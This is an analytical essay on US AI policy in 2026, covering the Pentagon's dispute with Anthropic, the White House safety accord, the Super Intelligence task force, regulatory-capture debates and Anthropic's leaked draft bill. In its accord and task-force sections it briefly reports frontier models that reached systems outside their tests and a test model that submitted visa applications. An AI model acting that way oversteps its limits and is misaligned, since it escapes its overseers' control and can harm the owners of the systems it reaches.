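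The June 2026 order did not yet exist, so critics of voluntary review can't blame this episode on it. The request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence for them because it came after the signing. Approving access customer by customer is closer to a licence than anything in the order, which gives officials no say over a developer's ordinary customers. But the agencies had not finished the voluntary framework, so this pressure also came from outside it.

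### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

Official policy came closest to requiring a real licence in early May, when Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release risky models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles publicly rebuked the comparison.

The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, and the company cannot sell the drug while it waits. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Hassett's version would have been an actual licensing requirement, which a president probably could not impose on models sold to Americans without a new statute.

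The FDA also shows how advice becomes compulsory. It labels its guidance on running clinical trials as nonbinding, but drug companies usually follow it because the FDA will later decide whether they can sell their drugs. The NSA makes no such decision about AI models, so developers have less reason to fear its opinion than drug companies have to fear the FDA's.

Wiles's rebuke and the disclaimer in the June order are good evidence that the White House did not intend to create a licence in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of what it would do after a serious attack. Hassett was one of the president's senior advisers, and others in the discussions before the signing had also wanted mandatory testing.

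### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest example of what a company can lose by refusing comes from a dispute over military use of AI, not over pre-release review. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the military's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

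Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to cancel its contract, invoke the Defense Production Act, and declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national defence and the other as a danger.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth initially said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

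The government had the right to buy its AI elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could have absorbed the loss of the contract alone, because its annual revenue was then running at about $14 billion. The designation was much more serious because it affected what other companies could buy, which turned a purchasing condition into a punishment. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in sales in 2026.

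Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's instruction to the other agencies. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, which kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but expedited the case and scheduled argument for May. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the designations were lawful.

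A company that wants to refuse a review can take some comfort from these rulings, because one judge acted within weeks. But Anthropic had a public record of threats to put before Judge Lin and still won only partial relief. A developer whose export licence merely took longer than usual would find it much harder to prove the reason for the delay.

The dispute is also evidence that the government needs the developers. In April, while the appeals court's ruling kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos. That month, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House. A company with the best model can refuse the government more safely than one whose product officials can easily replace.

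### The terms of the accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 came from an administration that had shown it could hurt a developer, but it asks for much less than the Pentagon did. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from breaking into other systems in unintended ways.
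2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties or timetable. It leaves open the possibility that the government will later write the steps into law.

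Six executives signed alongside Trump, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026): Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed. An AFP report in New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), noted that Microsoft is developing its own models.

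Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, so they have a lot of federal business to lose. If such dependence made refusal impossible, they should have been among the first to sign. This is only modest evidence, because declining to sign a pledge is easier than turning away officials who want to test a model.

The origins of the accord also make it look less like something the government imposed. *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarised reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. Rugaber and colleagues added that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to.

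The companies had reasons to be nervous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. The week before the lunch, Trump had said that the government would watch the industry "closely through the Department of Justice". But on the day of the signing he promised never to stifle AI, which suggests that he wasn't trying to frighten the companies into an agreement.

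Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that broke it, though he also thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code when calls for regulation were growing. Musk told reporters that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. David Sacks, who had opposed the voluntary review in May, was much happier with the accord and wrote, in a post quoted by Basu, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord does not give the government an early look at models, which was the part of the May 2026 draft that Sacks thought might turn into licensing.

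American law provides one possible answer to Barbry's question. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used its power over deceptive practices to sue firms that broke their published privacy promises. A developer that advertised outside audits but never commissioned any could face a similar case. A vague promise is harder to enforce, and the FTC would have to show that the deception mattered to consumers. Still, signing the accord may have created more legal risk than its lack of penalties suggests.

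### The task force's warning

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as further members. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, and is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune.

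Trump did not specify the task force's powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

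The task force's leaders also warned AI companies that week that late notification of incidents, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for developers to alert the government early to hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord.

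The accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government. Its internal reports go to each company's own board. Sixteen days after the signing, officials were using the language of a regulator to demand something the companies had not promised. The meeting had not discussed any new laws or rules. This demand comes closer to the critics' prediction than anything in the June 2026 order.

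The task force cannot fine anyone, but its leaders have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue companies. Michael led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic before the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and he will now run the system through which Anthropic reports its failures. A lawyer advising a developer would have to take the warning seriously, whatever the charter allows.

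There is still a good case for the demand. When a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim needs to know quickly, and the developer has an obvious reason to delay. Reporting after an incident is also less like licensing than review is, because it doesn't hold up a release. But the warning came without a public definition of "late" or of an adequate fix. Under a statute or a published rule, companies would know what they have to do and would have a way to contest a penalty.

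The Justice Department created its own, similarly named unit in November. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reported that the unit's job is to keep bad actors at home and abroad from manipulating the technology. Its purpose is not to supervise developers, but it puts prosecutors closer to the industry.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the main task force to let the six signatories set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force would then consider whether the body needed support from an executive order or a law.

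The comparison helps critics of voluntary schemes. Federal law requires most securities firms that deal with the public to belong to the financial body, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. A firm cannot resign and keep trading with the public. Without such a law, an AI body would have no comparable hold on a developer that wanted to leave, unless officials treated membership as a sign of good faith when they awarded contracts or approved exports. Congress would have to act openly to require membership, but officials could make it compulsory in practice without announcing it.

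### Whether a formal process would be better

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, answered this objection by arguing that without a formal process, the government still gets access to models, but through an arrangement that is "opaque and essentially lawless". Before the May 2026 draft appeared, Ball had helped propose a short period of early government access. Frazier and Rozenshtein used his argument against those who celebrated the cancelled signing. They argued that the alternative to the draft was officials negotiating through back channels, with different terms for each company.

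Events in 2026 support Ball's description of the alternative to formal review. The White House limited access to Mythos without a written rule, and nobody outside the talks could tell whether it was concerned about security or its own share of the computing power. A formal review has a stated purpose and an end date, so a developer can object when officials exceed either. On this view, the June order's 30-day limit protects companies, because the informal request to OpenAI had no end date.

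The argument is weakest where it assumes that a formal process will replace the informal one. That had not happened by the end of June, when officials made their request about GPT-5.6. Supporters can fairly answer that the framework was not ready until August. But officials then kept the framework secret. Even if the process now has rules, only the participants can read them, so a developer that relied on the framework for protection could not show the public what the government had promised.

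The episodes that most resemble de facto licensing, over Mythos, GPT-5.6 and Claude's military uses, took place outside the voluntary review, which is a problem for the review's critics. Cancelling it would have left in place the Pentagon's power over its suppliers and the Commerce Department's power over exports, while removing the only document in which the White House had set a limit on itself. The critics' fear that a later president could make the review compulsory is more persuasive, because a working system of tests would make that quicker to do.

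The administration could make refusal a real option by publishing the framework, sending all requests for early access through one office, and requiring officials to put their reasons in writing. The clearest evidence that this had worked would be a developer with a strong model declining the review, releasing the model on schedule, and keeping its contracts and export licences.

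## Whether early rules favour the largest companies

A developer may welcome a costly rule if it hurts competitors more. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for companies shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Critics of early action on AI describe three ways it could entrench the largest companies. Compliance may cost small companies a larger share of their revenue, the big developers may help write the standards, and officials may favour some companies when choosing the "trusted partners" who get new models early.

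### Why companies sometimes want regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors or support its prices. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get these favours, while each customer loses too little to fight them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate the two.

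Stigler presented this as the general rule, and even admirers think he went too far. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, which accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

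A company might support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 per customer to a large company's costs and $10 to its small rivals' costs. Some rivals raise their prices and others close, so the market price rises by $4. The large company now earns $3 more from each customer it keeps. If the price had risen by only 50 cents, the company would have lost 50 cents per customer and should have opposed the rule.

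### What compliance costs a start-up

Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing, which is $68 billion at an annual rate. The same $2 million would be about 0.003% of that.

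Anthropic would probably pay more than the start-up, because it has more models and officials would examine them more closely. But even a $100 million bill would be only about 0.15% of its revenue. To pay the same share of its revenue as the start-up, Anthropic would have to spend $13.6 billion a year.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would pay nothing under the revenue test, and almost certainly nothing under the compute test because it could not afford that much training.

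A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours.

| Training operations | Where the figure comes from | Approximate cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 | $14 million |
| 10^26 | The 2023 order and SB 53 | $139 million |
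| 10^27 | Sacks's estimate for today's leading models | $1.4 billion |

A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempts nearly every small company. A threshold of 10^25 could cover some of them, because start-ups spend their investors' money as well as their revenue. A company that had raised $50 million could pay for a run of that size before it had any customers. If the price of computing halves every two years, the run will cost about $3.5 million in four years.

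David Sacks made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill on 17 October, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that he repeated the criticism on 30 November, noting that the proposed cutoff was about a hundredth of the computing power behind the leading models.

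Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years if the forecast of 165 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 is about right. Many of those models will come from the same few companies.

His prediction becomes more plausible if a law also counts the computation used to train somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, then fine-tunes it for hospitals with another 1%. The fine-tuning takes 5 × 10^23 operations, which costs about $700,000 and is far below either threshold. But if the law adds the two amounts, the start-up becomes a frontier developer. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting only the computation each company does itself, but then someone could cheaply remove a model's safeguards without having to report it.

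### The 2023 objections from investors and open-source developers

The complaint that safety rules protect incumbents was already common when Biden signed the 2023 order. At a technology conference that September, the investor Bill Gurley drew on Stigler in a talk on regulatory capture. In late October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation by spreading fear. Meta was publishing its models' weights for anyone to download, so it also had an interest in the argument.

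The day after Biden signed the order, the Mozilla Foundation published a statement on AI safety and openness, signed by LeCun, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and others. They argued that public access to models lets outsiders find flaws, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Within days, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies wrote to Biden. They objected that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which began at tens of billions of parameters, would subject small companies and open-source developers to reporting rules meant for the largest companies.

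The investors' letter was a fair criticism of the definition but not of the rule that took effect first. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 2, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the order's interim threshold. The letter was more convincing as a warning about what the Commerce Department might do later, since the order let it change the reporting conditions.

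The 2023 order also required the department to study models with publicly available weights. Its report, in July 2024, recommended monitoring the risks of such models rather than restricting them. That month Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. That was below the order's threshold but well above the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic proposed two years later.

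### How rules affect open-weight developers

A reporting duty costs an open-weight developer about as much as it costs a closed developer. But developers cannot monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded the weights, so an open-weight developer could comply with a duty to do either only by not publishing the weights. Some developers, including universities and non-profit laboratories, also earn nothing when people use their models, so they cannot cover the cost of compliance from sales.

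Early rules can also hurt start-ups that do not train their own models. Many build their products on open models, which they can run on their own or rented computers. If a rule drove those models off the market, the start-ups would have to buy from one of the few closed developers, even if the rule exempted them.

In July 2026, 235 companies made this argument to the government in a letter organised by Microsoft. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, the signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI joined later. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation.

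Large companies had something to gain as well as small ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. The largest companies are therefore on both sides of the dispute, which makes it hard to describe safety rules as simply a plan by big technology companies against small ones.

Anthropic did not sign. In its response three days later, it warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". However, requiring every powerful model to have safeguards that its users cannot remove would have much the same effect on open-weight developers as a ban.

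That burden could still be justified. Nobody can recall an open model, so the public has a stronger interest in checking it before release. A rule that treats open and closed models differently is evidence of regulatory capture only if the difference in treatment is unrelated to the difference in danger.

### Who supplies the expertise

Officials who know less than the companies they regulate have to ask those companies for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture does not require corruption. It also warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from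 professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching, whose members might want strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

A standard can favour a company without anyone intending it. If officials ask Anthropic how to test a model for hacking ability, it will naturally describe the tests it already runs. A rule based on that advice would cost Anthropic almost nothing, while a competitor with different methods would have to rebuild its tests.

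For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider at all, and ten described influence through academic research. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. This is nearly the opposite of the fear that big companies will obtain strict rules to drive out small ones. However, the interviews only show what experts believe and do not measure how often such influence occurs.

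For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then extracted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This does not fit one theory of regulatory capture, which holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. A small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of commenters' citations to their own work.

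This is good evidence against one way of capturing a regulator, and Tran and colleagues claim no more than that. They did not test whether agencies did what businesses wanted, and earlier studies they reviewed found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influenced final rules. Companies can also make their case in private.

This limitation matters for executive orders because a president does not have to invite comments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw the wording of the May 2026 draft and suggested changes, but smaller developers and the public had no formal chance to respond. The finished framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its definition of a covered model suits the companies that attended the briefings.

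### Choosing the trusted partners

The June 2026 order imposes no compliance cost on a company that stays out of the voluntary programme, so the usual argument about start-ups hardly applies. Its effect on competition would come mainly from the selection of trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and gives a rejected company no way to appeal.

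Early access to a model could be worth a lot. Suppose two security companies are competing for a contract to protect a chain of hospitals, and only one has had a powerful new model for the past month. That company can win the contract by finding flaws in the hospitals' software that its competitor cannot. By the time the competitor gets the model, the hospitals may have signed for several years.

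A list of partners full of large companies would be weak evidence of favouritism, because there are sound reasons to choose them. If the maker of a popular operating system fixes a flaw, it protects hundreds of millions of people at once, while a small company's patch may protect a few thousand. Each additional partner also gives thieves another chance to steal the model, which is a reason to keep the list short.

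The conflicts of interest are still real. A developer might favour its best customers or the companies that have invested in it, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. Officials might favour companies that support the president, which Frazier and Rozenshtein counted among the risks of the May draft.

Officials had already controlled access to models by other means that summer. According to Fortune, the Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Customers in lower tiers had to compete with companies that had the full model. The administration could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing the criteria for trusted partners, naming the companies afterwards, and reserving places for small makers of widely used software.

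### The companies' own calls for limits

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at first, and Willison counted 1,324 five days later. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

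In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one. The signatories explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the standard model of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both proceed carefully and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A law that binds both developers solves the problem.

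The prisoner's dilemma gives an innocent reason why a company would ask the government to restrain it. But the same payoffs describe two companies that want to fix prices, each tempted to undercut the other. The two cases differ in their effect on everyone else, since price fixing takes money from customers, while a slower pace might protect the public from a disaster as well as making customers wait for better products. The model therefore shows that a company could reasonably make such a request in good faith, but not whether a particular company has done so.

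Amodei went further than the employees' letter on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. The Associated Press reported that Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development. Parekh (2026) explained how these would work in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Companies would have to assess models they used only internally. The government could block a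 training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by Axios on 2 December, collected similar appeals that other companies made that week. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for an international agreement on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

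### Sacks's charge and the replies to it

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company that sells a single family of models. He also wrote that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want to block new competitors.

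Supporters of regulation have two main replies. The first, from VandeHei and Allen, is that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is true, but it partly concedes Sacks's point, because it is a reason to apply the rules to small developers. The better reply is that a threshold can exempt them. Amodei also wants to decide which models to hold back by testing what they can do, so a harmless custom model would not be held back even if its training used a lot of computing power.

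In September Sacks had made a different argument, that developers who want to slow down do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is correct for one company acting alone, but competitors that agree to slow down together could violate antitrust law, so they have good reason to want the government involved. A company that slows down alone also cannot be sure that the public will be any safer, because its rivals may take the lead.

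Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei is sincere but distrusted his plan. Karpf wrote that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would have to change little because it already does much of the testing it wants to require of others. Karpf was also sceptical of evaluators who work inside the companies, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator on a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a model, but they have legal authority. Karpf thought the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

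People can also support the same rule out of sincere belief or self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to examine how the law worked, but not to doubt the Baptists' sincerity.

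### Anthropic's leaked bill

The best evidence of what a leading developer asks for in private is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

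AI safety advocates were angry because they found the bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would consider the harm that blocking the model might cause. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Hashim praised the bill's provisions on security and on AI that automates research, but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July.

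Sacks and Hashim described different forms of capture. Sacks thought the bill would impose costs on small companies, while Hashim thought it would shield Anthropic from the government. The two complaints partly offset each other. If developers can choose the least demanding evaluator, start-ups will be able to afford audits, but the audits won't improve safety much.

Hashim attributed the weakness to fear, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. A company that was once given 90 minutes to comply with an export order might reasonably want a judge to review the next one. But a bill can require fair procedures without telling the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model and ignore the harm of releasing it.

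Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. He added, in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that congressional offices had wanted to see what a bill could look like. Mowshowitz replied that a draft shown to lawmakers amounts to a request. According to Hashim, Cimino also admitted that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, linked that promise to the criticism from safety advocates. Amodei's November plan would let states go further than federal law in most areas and would let companies be sued even if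 they had followed the rules.

### How to tell a warning from self-interest

A public call for regulation is weak evidence of motive, because a company could make one either out of fear of a disaster or to shut out competitors. Choices that only one of these motives would be likely to produce are stronger evidence. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, a self-interested company should prefer costs that are the same for every company, low thresholds, and standards that match its existing practice. A company worried about catastrophe should be willing to exempt harmless small developers and accept rules that fall hardest on itself. It should also ask for the same things in private as in public.

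| Position | What it would cost the supporter | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Slower growth for companies in which many signatories own shares | It asks only for tools, so it costs nothing yet |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Regular audits and reports | Anthropic could choose its evaluator, and the government would find it hard to block a model |
| Amodei's plan, November | Officials could stop Anthropic's training runs | Anthropic already does some of what the plan requires |
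| OpenAI's essay, November | Limits on its most capable models | It names no enforcer |

Amodei's November plan is the least favourable to the largest companies. Giving the government power to stop a training run would affect only a handful of companies, including Anthropic. The proposed waiting period is harder to judge. It would delay the leading developers, but if every developer had to wait equally long at the same stage, none could overtake Anthropic by rushing.

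Voluntary sacrifices also offer some evidence of companies' motives. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company much. A sincere company caught in a prisoner's dilemma might well make a small sacrifice alone and propose a larger one for everybody, but so might a company that wanted good publicity.

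OpenAI's earlier record is a reason to compare companies' private lobbying with their public statements. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. The following month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

### The same test for opponents of the May 2026 draft

People who lobby against rules can be self-interested too. Sacks's firm invests in technology start-ups, so he has a financial reason to oppose regulation that might burden them. His argument about fixed costs fits the May draft poorly, since it was voluntary and covered only models with advanced cyber abilities. At the time, he opposed the draft for other reasons, citing delay, China and the risk that it would later become compulsory. However, he accepted the June order once it had a shorter review and applied only to advanced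 models, which is consistent with his stated concerns.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are harder to assess because Musk and Meta both deny that they caused the cancellation. If they opposed the draft, their commercial interest is not obvious. A review would have delayed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the immediate reason for it, and might have helped xAI and Meta catch up. But Musk and Zuckerberg could also have expected their own models to need review soon. Musk had supported SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024, even though it would have bound xAI, which is evidence that his support was sincere. Meta had opposed that bill. Zuckerberg later drafted the White House accord, which contains no penalties.

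OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the May draft, which could have delayed their releases by up to 90 days but would have placed no burden on a start-up with a weak model. Their support is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. They may still have been acting in their own interest, since both already allowed government testing and might have gained from more predictable treatment.

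The companies' influence over the outcome was also uneven. Sacks helped stop an order within hours, but Congress had passed no law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, despite support from the heads of most leading developers.

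## What the orders achieved and how long it lasted

Agencies carried out most of the 2023 order's early tasks, but Trump revoked the order before its reporting requirement produced anything the public could judge. The institute that tested developers' models continued under a new name. Under the June 2026 order, agencies have set up the clearinghouse for software flaws and written the voluntary framework, but they have kept most of the details secret.

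### How many deadlines agencies met

The Biden White House said agencies met every deadline in the 2023 order's first year. A fact sheet from October 2024, quoted by Axios (2024), put the number of completed actions at "more than one hundred in all".

Independent checks confirmed most, but not all, of the requirements that the White House claimed were complete. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counted a requirement as implemented only if it found public evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheets. After 90 days it could confirm 11 of the 21 claimed requirements. After 180 days it could confirm 49 of 69, or 71%.

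Stanford HAI classed another 11 of the 69 as in progress and found no conclusive evidence about the remaining nine. If agencies had finished those nine without announcing it, the total would rise to 58, or 84%. Part of the gap may be due to poor publicity rather than missed deadlines. Only a few agencies published clear updates, and the White House's lists included some activities the order did not require.

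In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on 13 requirements for managing AI and hiring people who understand it. All were due by the end of March, and agencies had fully implemented them by June. GAO had picked requirements with clear expectations, which were probably easier to finish and to check. Stanford's researchers stopped updating the status of each requirement that same month, so there is no comparable check on the White House's total for the full year.

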